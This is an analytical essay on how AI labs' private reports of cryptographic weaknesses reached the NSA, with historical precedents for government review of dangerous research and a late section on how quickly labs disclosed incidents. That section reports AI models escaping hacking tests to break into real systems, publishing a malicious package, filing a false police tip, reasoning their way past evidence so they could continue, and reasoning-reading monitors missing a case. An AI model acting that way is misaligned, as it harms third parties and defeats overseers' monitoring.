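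Neither notice named a weakened algorithm, described an attack or gave a date of discovery. The NSA did not name the companies, as Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Three days later the companies identified themselves, but said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody had said whether the discoveries weaken some of the assumptions behind the affected standards or break the standards completely.

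### What journalists have reported

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began talking privately with the NSA and CAISI in the summer, according to the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies said they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

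The New York Times gives later dates. Its 7 December story, as summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), says that Anthropic found "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely replicated it in November. The newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was. Some of its sources said the attack was more than theoretical and would not need a quantum computer. One of them said it seemed to affect only a weaker version of the method.

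Both accounts could be true. The companies may have warned officials in the summer that their models were getting good at this kind of mathematics, then reported a specific flaw in the autumn. In that case, the government would have known about the capability for several months before it warned the public, but about the flaw for two months at most.

It is also unclear how independent the two discoveries were. The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, but "replicated" could mean that OpenAI knew what to look for. If OpenAI didn't know, it caught up in only about a month, and a foreign laboratory might not need much longer.

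Several news organisations reported that the NSA had asked the companies to stop this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times's account that the agency made the request some weeks before December and wanted the companies to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. A later article, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), cites Reuters's sources as saying that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI's pause became public on 30 November. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied, and wrote that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The companies did not mention a request or a pause in their joint statement.

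On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing the stories about a pause. But the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The denial does not settle the matter, because an agency could ask for a halt in one small field and still truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI as a whole.

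### Why defenders can act without the details

Computers on the internet use public-key cryptography mainly to agree on a secret key with a computer they have never contacted, and to sign data so that others can check where it came from. For both, most systems have long relied on elliptic curves or on RSA, which is safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. A large quantum computer could break both methods, so NIST has been publishing replacement standards since 2024. Several rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

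An engineer replacing an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, the new standard for agreeing on keys, only has to know where the curve is in use. The work is the same whether the threat comes from a quantum computer or from new mathematics, provided the replacement doesn't share the weakness. The companies say the new standards don't share it, because they rest on different mathematical principles.

Key agreement is more urgent than signatures. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once someone can break the encryption, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. A forged signature is useful only while people still trust the old signing key, so signatures can wait a little longer. President Trump's Executive Order 14412, signed in June 2026, also puts key agreement first, with a 2030 deadline for key agreement on the government's most important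 systems and a 2031 deadline for signatures.

The work takes years because cryptography is almost everywhere. The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings* dates the start of the shift to around 2016, and the shift is far from finished. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses a vulnerable algorithm, including inside products it bought from other companies. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can use it. Some equipment keeps the same built-in encryption for its whole working life, so a power company that buys a controller with a vulnerable algorithm now may have to replace the hardware later.

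The table shows the main targets.

| Who | What they plan to finish | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migration of their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Migration to post-quantum standards | 2029 |
| US government | Key agreement on high-value and high-impact systems | 2030 |
| US government | Signatures on the same systems | 2031 |
| US government | The rest of the agencies' migration | 2035 |

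Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, but moved the date to mid-2027. The change gave other organisations a useful signal, because the two companies know what the attack can do and are spending their own money. But the date is hard for others to copy because, unlike a hospital or a railway, both companies are young, have many engineers and own little old equipment.

### What the vague warning cost

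The government's two notices seemed to contradict each other. The joint agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

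The NSA's statement and the joint agencies' statement can be reconciled. The NSA was writing for people who run military networks and may have to keep secrets from foreign states for decades, while the joint agencies were writing for everyone, about the present. A bank manager who read both would have had trouble working this out.

The timing added to the confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM. Within three days, the public heard both that AI had found a weakness in the new encryption and that everyone should hurry to adopt it. On 2 December Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the government's warning referred to the lattice research. The companies did not rule this out until 5 December.

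Anthropic's lattice result gives no reason to delay migration. Sabin reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The NSA left the lattice-based standards in its guidance. But Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in this family of methods had fallen, so an organisation that migrates now may one day have to migrate again. The NSA's advice to build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap algorithms quickly, therefore seems sensible.

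In the absence of details, online speculation grew more dire, according to Johnson, and included fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed to the NSA a claim it had not made. Experts consulted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly. They were right about the public evidence but had not seen the private evidence that prompted the warning.

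Owners of cryptocurrency had the most obvious reason to worry, because bitcoin's transaction signatures rely on an elliptic curve. Bitcoin fell from about $59,600 at the close on Tuesday 1 December to about $43,300 on Saturday, before the companies published their statement. According to the Rupture Brief, which cites Bitcoin Magazine, the price then rose to nearly $44,700 within three minutes and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Nobody can say how much of the week's fall the official notices caused, because rumours were circulating before them. The short rally suggests that the reassurance didn't answer the owners' main question, whether the weakness affected bitcoin's curve.

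### Who could prepare

Anthropic and OpenAI were in the best position to use the private period. They could limit access to the findings, guard the models that had produced them and start planning their own migration. The government could assess the discoveries and write guidance, which the NSA had ready to publish with its warning. Officials also had time to bring in others. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the call by 3 December. The quick response suggests that at least some of them had heard beforehand, although none of the public statements mentions this.

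Browser makers took the most concrete step. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a certification authority signs and the visitor's browser checks. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published the day after the warning, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. Anyone visiting a site that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains* (2026) reports the same date for Edge.

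Website operators therefore have 102 days from Google's announcement to replace the affected certificates. Such a deadline is possible because a few companies control the browsers and can set a date for everyone else. Google will accept replacements that aren't post-quantum if they come from authorities that use stronger conventional keys, and it expects post-quantum certificates to become available early in 2027. This stopgap would help little against a large quantum computer, but it could remove a weakness that affects only some elliptic curves.

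Google mentioned "increased urgency" without linking the change to any particular finding. But anyone trying to guess which algorithm the AI companies had attacked could now see which one Google was rushing to remove. A guess based on that might be wrong, since companies retire old algorithms for many reasons. Defenders who act on a secret warning will often reveal part of it, especially when they have to tell millions of website operators what to change.

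Most other organisations learned nothing they could use until 2 December. Before then, a small bank with one security engineer had no reason to list the algorithms it used, and after the warning it still could not tell which systems to fix first. Cryptocurrency developers were worse off, because their users have to agree on a change and then move their own money. The developers also did not know whether the weakness extended to their curve, which has the same key length as P-256 but a different equation.

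Some people could not have prepared at all. US officials fear that China could eventually decrypt data it has stolen over roughly the past 15 years, according to the New York Times story. New encryption can't protect a file that a spy has already copied. The owner can change a stolen password or move an informant to safety, but can't take back a medical record.

So far, the months of private notice seem to have produced guidance, better security at two companies and perhaps a head start for a few large technology firms. Most of the repair began after the public warning. If the flaw dates from October, the government took at most two months to warn the public, which is fairly quick for a problem that several agencies had to assess. VandeHei reports that the NSA published sooner than the companies had expected and that they were pleased. If the companies had given officials good evidence of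 the capability in the summer, the government could have urged faster migration then, without any specific flaw to reveal. The June executive order was already in place, but its deadlines were years away.

Some of the benefit is impossible to measure now. A foreign intelligence service that found the same weakness would keep quiet about it, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the secrecy worked. Outsiders also can't estimate how much data a faster warning would have protected until they know which algorithms the attack affects and how much computing power it needs. It will be easier to check whether defenders used the time well. By the middle of 2027, anyone will be able to see how many websites have changed their certificates and whether the two companies met their deadline.

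### Caution, and the case for telling cryptographers sooner

The officials had good reasons to keep the method secret. Most users will need years to replace their encryption, and publication would expose data that has already been stolen, which no fix can protect. There also seem to be few likely attackers. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters on 4 December that there was no current concern about criminals using AI to carry out such an attack, which would "continue to be the domain of national security". If only a few states could use the method, keeping it from them for even a year could protect a lot.

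But those states are also the most capable of finding the method themselves, and they now know it exists. If the chance that the secret survives halves every 24 months, the secret has about a 77% chance of lasting the nine months from October 2026 to the middle of 2027, but only a 25% chance of lasting four years. If the chance halves every two months, the secret has only about a 4% chance of lasting nine months. Nobody knows the true rate, but the calculation shows why the companies' own deadline is much safer than the government's, and why secrecy can't replace a faster migration.

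There is a case for telling outside cryptographers sooner, even if the method stays unpublished. Anthropic showed its lattice result to the Cryptography Incident Review Group and the government before publication, and when the news came out, independent experts could explain how little it threatened. The companies and agencies have not mentioned any similar review of the withheld findings. The public has only their word that the danger is limited, and two of them sell AI models.

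Outside experts could also look for what the finders missed. If the attack extends to larger keys, or to another method that the guidance recommends as a stopgap, organisations would waste a year moving to something they would also have to replace. The NSA employs many capable cryptographers who can do this work, but it also breaks foreign codes, so people outside the United States may want a second opinion from someone who doesn't. The agency's advice to abandon older methods is some evidence that it was not trying to preserve the weakness for its own use.

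Officials could reply that each additional expert might leak the method or have it stolen. That risk is a strong reason to keep the group small and exclude anyone who can't store the material securely, but a weaker reason to have no outside reviewers, since employees of at least two companies and several government agencies already knew something about the findings. The companies also didn't use a zero-knowledge proof to publish the computing resources the attack would need, as Google had done in March.

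Naming the affected algorithm is a harder decision, because a rival who knows the name knows where to search. But The New York Times connected the findings to elliptic curves within five days of the government's warning, and Google's announcement had already given readers a reason to suspect one curve. If officials had given the name and a rough measure of severity on 2 December, banks could have decided which systems to upgrade first, and bitcoin's owners might have learned whether the warning concerned them. The officials may have had a reason they can't disclose for withholding even this. On the public evidence, they were right to keep the method secret, but they could probably have named the algorithm when they issued the warning and asked a few outside cryptographers to confirm how serious the weakness was.

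## Whether reporting to government leads to government control of research

The NSA heard about the cryptography findings before the public did, and it reportedly asked the companies to pause the research. Some researchers fear that reporting to a government usually ends this way. The first agency to learn of a result can press for a delay, classify the result or quietly use it against foreign targets, and the finder may have no way to object.

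Supporters of early notice reply that some findings are too dangerous for the finder to judge alone. A mathematician with a new theorem doesn't know which government coding machines it would weaken. Wallerstein (1982) noted in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the United States still used some coding equipment from just after the Second World War, while the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030. Finders also have their own interests, since a company wants to release its model and a scientist wants credit for a discovery. But Wallerstein added that businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security.

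The US government has had this argument at least twice before, over cryptography in the late 1970s and over bird flu in 2011.

### Cryptography, 1977 to 1982

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, planned a symposium with several important papers on encryption. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the authors and the society could face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the universities would back them legally, and the government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

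The secrecy orders that followed had legal force. The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that describing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The letter gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, covering a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After widely reported protests, the government withdrew both orders in 1978, Davida's within about two months.

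In 1980 the NSA tried to influence research before it began. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, had agreed to show the agency its cryptography proposals. The NSA objected to two, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, co-inventors of RSA encryption, and suggested that the researchers ask the agency about funding instead. The foundation funded both projects anyway. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any result that might need classifying, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. Rivest's university, MIT, negotiated different wording because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts, and so found this requirement unnecessary.

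A study group of nine, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, then looked for a lasting arrangement. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy the NSA really needed, and proposed a voluntary system:

1. The NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
2. The agency returned each manuscript promptly and explained any changes it wanted, as far as it could.
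3. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author could still publish, whatever the panel decided.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the review. The NSA had raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these were settled. The review therefore seems to have blocked no papers, although the researchers may have changed or cut something in those two.

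Davida, the study group's only dissenter, warned that voluntary review could be a first step toward compulsory review, while the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, wrote that mathematicians had been free from such restraint "until now". The government never made the review compulsory, but it continued to use export rules against open research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials had restricted talks at scientific meetings inside the United States, on the theory that letting a foreigner hear technical data could count as exporting it. It also lists the NSA's review of conference material among the practices that had provoked conflict with academics.

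The voluntary review was much easier to run than a similar scheme for AI would be. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen cryptographers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work well. No agency has comparable expertise in every field that an AI model might affect.

### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with US government funding found ways to make H5N1, a bird flu virus, spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

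The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had no power to stop publication, but both journals waited. The government also wanted to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but found no workable way to do so. Export rules were part of the difficulty, because they exempt openly published research but might not have exempted a paper with a restricted version.

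In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted a year. The following month, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In late March the board read revised versions and changed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's main findings. *Nature* published one paper in May and *Science* published the other in June, so the request delayed them by about half a year.

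Researchers still disagreed about whether the board was right. Those who favoured publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had designed the March meeting to produce its result. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government before sending his revised paper to *Science*. His institution challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether scientists needed such licences.

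On the first day of the board's March meeting, the US government issued a new policy for research it funded. Agencies had to look for projects that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment, then agree with the researchers on how to reduce the risk. If that was not enough, an agency could ask for cuts to a paper, classify the research or stop paying for it. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, officials went further and paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS until December 2017.

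The bird flu case supports the worry about government control better than the cryptography case does. The board's request did little lasting damage to the two papers, but the dispute helped bring about controls on many later projects. Those controls may have been justified. A funding agency that reviews an experiment before it starts can also avoid the board's problem of containing a result that two teams and several reviewers already knew.

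### Agencies that both attack and defend

The advisory board had no use for a deadly virus, but an intelligence agency may want to exploit a software flaw. The NSA's foreign targets often use the same software as the American networks it protects. If the NSA tells the software maker about a flaw, it will probably lose a way to spy, but if it keeps quiet, hospitals and businesses stay exposed. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the NSA had kept secret some flaws in Microsoft's software, which later leaked. Criminals built them into WannaCry, an attack that crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

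The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the American procedure for deciding whether to keep or disclose such flaws. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets a general preference for disclosure, unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It works as follows:

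1. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends it to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies have seven business days to discuss it.
4. A review board from ten departments and agencies, including Treasury, Commerce, Defense and the CIA, approves what they have agreed or votes on a disputed case. It considers how widely people use the product, how much they rely on it and how severe the flaw is.
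5. An agency that loses the vote has five business days to take the dispute to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the software maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counts 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023, ten of them as a result of the yearly reconsideration of earlier cases. Outsiders can't tell how many others the government kept, because the number submitted goes to Congress in a classified report. The intelligence agencies also don't record how many of the disclosed flaws were patched. A classified annex exempts certain categories of flaws from review altogether, and agreements with foreign or private partners can limit what the government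 may disclose. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023* calls these loopholes.

An AI developer can largely keep its software findings out of this process by telling the maintainers before, or at the same time as, the government. The process covers only flaws that are not publicly known, and under its charter, a flaw is publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it. It also exempts flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. An agency could still exploit the flaw until users installed the patch, but it could not keep the flaw secret from the maintainers.

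This approach works less well for a weakness in encryption, which may have no single maintainer. Under the charter, weaknesses in any NSA-approved encryption go to the NSA, which then submits them for review. The process deals with weaknesses in information systems, so it has no procedure for capability reports. If the NSA spends a month testing a model that excels at finding flaws, the flaws it finds may go to the review board, but the board has no say over how else the agency uses the model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, noted that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's testing programme. Nothing public indicates that the NSA has used a developer's model against foreign targets. The testing framework is supposed to set rules on how agencies may use the models, but outsiders have not seen them.

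### A framework that only participants can read

The White House completed the framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News checked in September, although the June executive order did not classify it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

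Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended White House meetings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It leaves out open models. Officials from several agencies review each model in a high-security environment that keeps detailed records of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release. This gives testers a realistic product but gives officials less warning, because a company may already have used the model internally for months.

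The government has good reason to hide test questions that a company could use to train its model to pass, or from which an attacker could learn what the NSA can detect. It is less clear why the government should hide the deadlines, the confidentiality rules, or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

### Models delayed or withdrawn

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slowed unreleased models, which amounted to a kind of secret regulatory regime. He approved of the cooperation but could not explain the secrecy. He didn't name the models or say how many there were, so "several" might mean only the three cases already public or include others.

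In two of the public cases, the Commerce Department used a legal order. On 12 June it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it revealed a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find.

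According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was legally unusual because Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. Commerce had long published advice that using software over the internet was not an export. Officials once made a similar argument against cryptographers whose talks foreigners might hear. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and at the end of June it lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic accepted conditions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

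In the third, milder case, OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before its release, and two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to start with customers the administration had approved. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

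Officials have denied that they control releases. In July, a White House official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports a similar denial but also cites a CNBC report that the companies' lists of early partners would need government approval. Barrett reported that the NSA also disputed in December that it was slowing AI. None of these statements directly addresses VandeHei's claim about several models. The July statement is consistent with OpenAI's case, since OpenAI agreed to a request, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commerce order of June, which Anthropic had to obey.

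These cases support the worry about government control, though they don't show that reporting alone causes it. OpenAI told the government about its model and then had to delay a full release. O'Brien quotes David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's science and technology council, complaining that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". So Anthropic's earlier candour may have made officials quicker to act against it. But the June order reportedly came after another American company told senior officials about a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not have prevented that by keeping quiet. If one company's private warning can lead to another's product being taken off the market, the second company needs a chance to see and answer the evidence.

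The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the administration's steps amount to a licensing regime and wants Congress to limit the president's control over AI models. Despite its dispute with the government, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Governments that hear late

Allied governments were already trying to get access to the strongest models before the June order. In May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that European governments wanted models such as Mythos for their own security testing. When Anthropic's models went offline, some allies lost tools they had been using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the risk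 of relying on American companies was a prominent subject at the G7 summit that month.

Allied officials have said little in public about being left out. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" under the American framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Allies may prefer to negotiate in private because they depend on the United States for access.

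Britain has the most to lose, because its AI Security Institute had been testing American models before release. Anthropic lists the institute among those that spent weeks trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A short head start might help the United States repair systems that only it uses. A head start makes less sense for most software, because hospitals in London and Chicago often run the same operating system, and British testers might find something that the Americans missed.

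The EU's legal powers over AI developers are most useful once a company offers its model in Europe. If an American company gives a model only to American partners for several months, European officials may have little opportunity to use those powers.

A developer outside the United States can report a software flaw directly to the maintainers, wherever they are, and to CERT/CC or its own country's cybersecurity agency. A European company that has signed the EU's code can describe a dangerous capability to the AI Office, and a company elsewhere can approach its national AI institute if its country has one. Telling two or three friendly governments on the same day would make it harder for any one of them to suppress or exploit the finding, but would also increase the risk of leaks.

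A developer who works abroad can still come under government control. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam but faced both a Dutch licensing office and, because of his funding, an American advisory board. A foreign company that keeps its model on servers in the United States might also come under the export rules that Commerce applied to Anthropic.

### Safeguards for the finder

A government could keep its power to delay the publication of dangerous findings and still give the people who make them better protection than they have now. The table compares what the main systems have offered them.

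| System | Time limit | Reasons given to the finder | Appeal | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order on Davida's device, 1978 | None stated | None | None stated | The order existed, because Davida's case reached the press |
| Voluntary cryptography review | Prompt reply, no fixed number of days | As far as feasible | Panel of five | About 46 papers reviewed, two flagged |
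| H5N1 advisory board | None | Yes | No formal route, but the board reconsidered | Both papers in full |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Yearly review of each flaw kept | No duty to explain to outsiders | For agencies only | Number of flaws disclosed, but not the number kept |
| Commerce order on Anthropic, June 2026 | None known | No specific details | Court | Mainly what Anthropic and the press reported |
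| Testing framework, August 2026 | Up to 30 days | Unpublished | Unpublished | Leaked outline |

The 60-day limit in Adleman's grant is a useful model because the researcher could publish if officials did not decide in time. Some repairs take much longer, so officials should be able to extend a delay, but only by giving a new written reason each time. Without that requirement, an agency could keep a finding secret long after everyone had installed the patch.

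Written reasons would have been especially useful in June, when Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding and the government may have known something the company didn't. A short document describing the technique, the harm officials expected and what the company had to fix would have let both sides check both possibilities. If the full reasons are secret, the agency could give them to a few company employees with security clearances and give everyone else a summary.

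Appeals need reviewers who are independent of the agency and can decide within days. The cryptographers' panel was reasonably independent, since the NSA's director chose only two of its five members. Courts are more independent, but most lawsuits take longer to decide than the 18 days that Commerce's controls on Anthropic lasted. A standing panel of cleared scientists and judges could hear appeals while a restriction was still in force. The finder should also be able to appeal, which the Vulnerabilities Equities Process doesn't allow.

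The government should also publish what it withheld once the danger has passed, as *Science* and *Nature* eventually did with the flu papers. Some methods may have to stay secret for decades, but the government could still publish each year how many findings and models officials reviewed, how many they delayed and for how long, and how often someone else published the same result in the meantime.

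## Whether developers will report against their own interest

Time limits and appeals would make it safer for a company to report to a government. The company would still have to decide whether to report, and outsiders often would not know if it chose not to.

### What a report costs and what it earns

A company that reports a problem can give evidence to people who want to sue it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawsuit followed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A report can also leak, or lead officials to ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6. Anthropic had to withdraw two models for 18 days because of a warning from another company.

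Reporting also benefits developers. Banks and hospitals may prefer to buy from a company that admits its mistakes, and officials may be more lenient with one they trust. A company that warns of a frightening capability also shows customers how good its model is. In September, AI executives signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves and described as "morally binding".

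A company that cared only about money would report misuse potential only if reporting cost less than the expected loss from hiding it, which is the chance that someone else exposes it multiplied by what the company would then lose. In an invented example where reporting costs $20 million in delayed sales and exposure costs $100 million, the company would report only if the chance of exposure was above 20%. Adding California's maximum fine of $1 million to the cost of exposure would lower that threshold to 19.8%. An outside inspection that doubled the chance of exposure would make far more difference. Many people would report out of conscience, but the comparison helps to explain what companies did in 2026.

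### How quickly companies reported in 2026

In each of the break-ins below, a company was testing a model's hacking skills on invented targets, and the model reached real ones over the internet. Irregular, a testing firm, built the tests for all three companies. The false tip came from a different kind of exercise. The dates for Anthropic come from its own reports and ABC News, and those for Google come mainly from *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). CNN reported Meta's confirmation in August.

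| Case | Event | Company learned of it | People affected heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three break-ins | From April | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Google, three break-ins | May | Late July, according to Irregular | No date given | 18 September |
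| Meta, one break-in | No date given | Late July, according to Irregular | No date given | August |

Anthropic found and disclosed its incidents quickly once it started looking for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July. The company stopped all its hacking tests that day, found the three incidents the next day and published them within a week. In the most serious one, a Claude model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

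But Anthropic only started looking because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Its first search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for an investigation METR was preparing. Those records contained the fourth break-in, by then about seven months old. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as bad. METR's inquiry therefore helped to expose an incident before the inquiry had formally begun, and hiding the incident from investigators who were about to read the files would have been risky.

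The Philadelphia case is a better test of whether Anthropic will report without pressure. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a police form about an unsolved murder and wrote that it might have information. The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic reported the tip even though almost nobody could have exposed the company. But the tip had done no damage, so Anthropic risked fairly little by admitting to it.

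The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, compared with three days in July. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the 72-day wait, which depends on how closely the company monitors its models. Monitoring is also getting harder. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the case of the malicious package because they treated its targets as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

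Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that covered the tip, did not name the organisations involved, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

In July Anthropic blamed the break-ins mainly on the test set-up, and thought that its models had believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. The company wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.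 A first notice could avoid this problem by giving the facts that affected people need, such as which systems a model entered and what it took, and leaving the explanation for later.

### Why Google kept quiet

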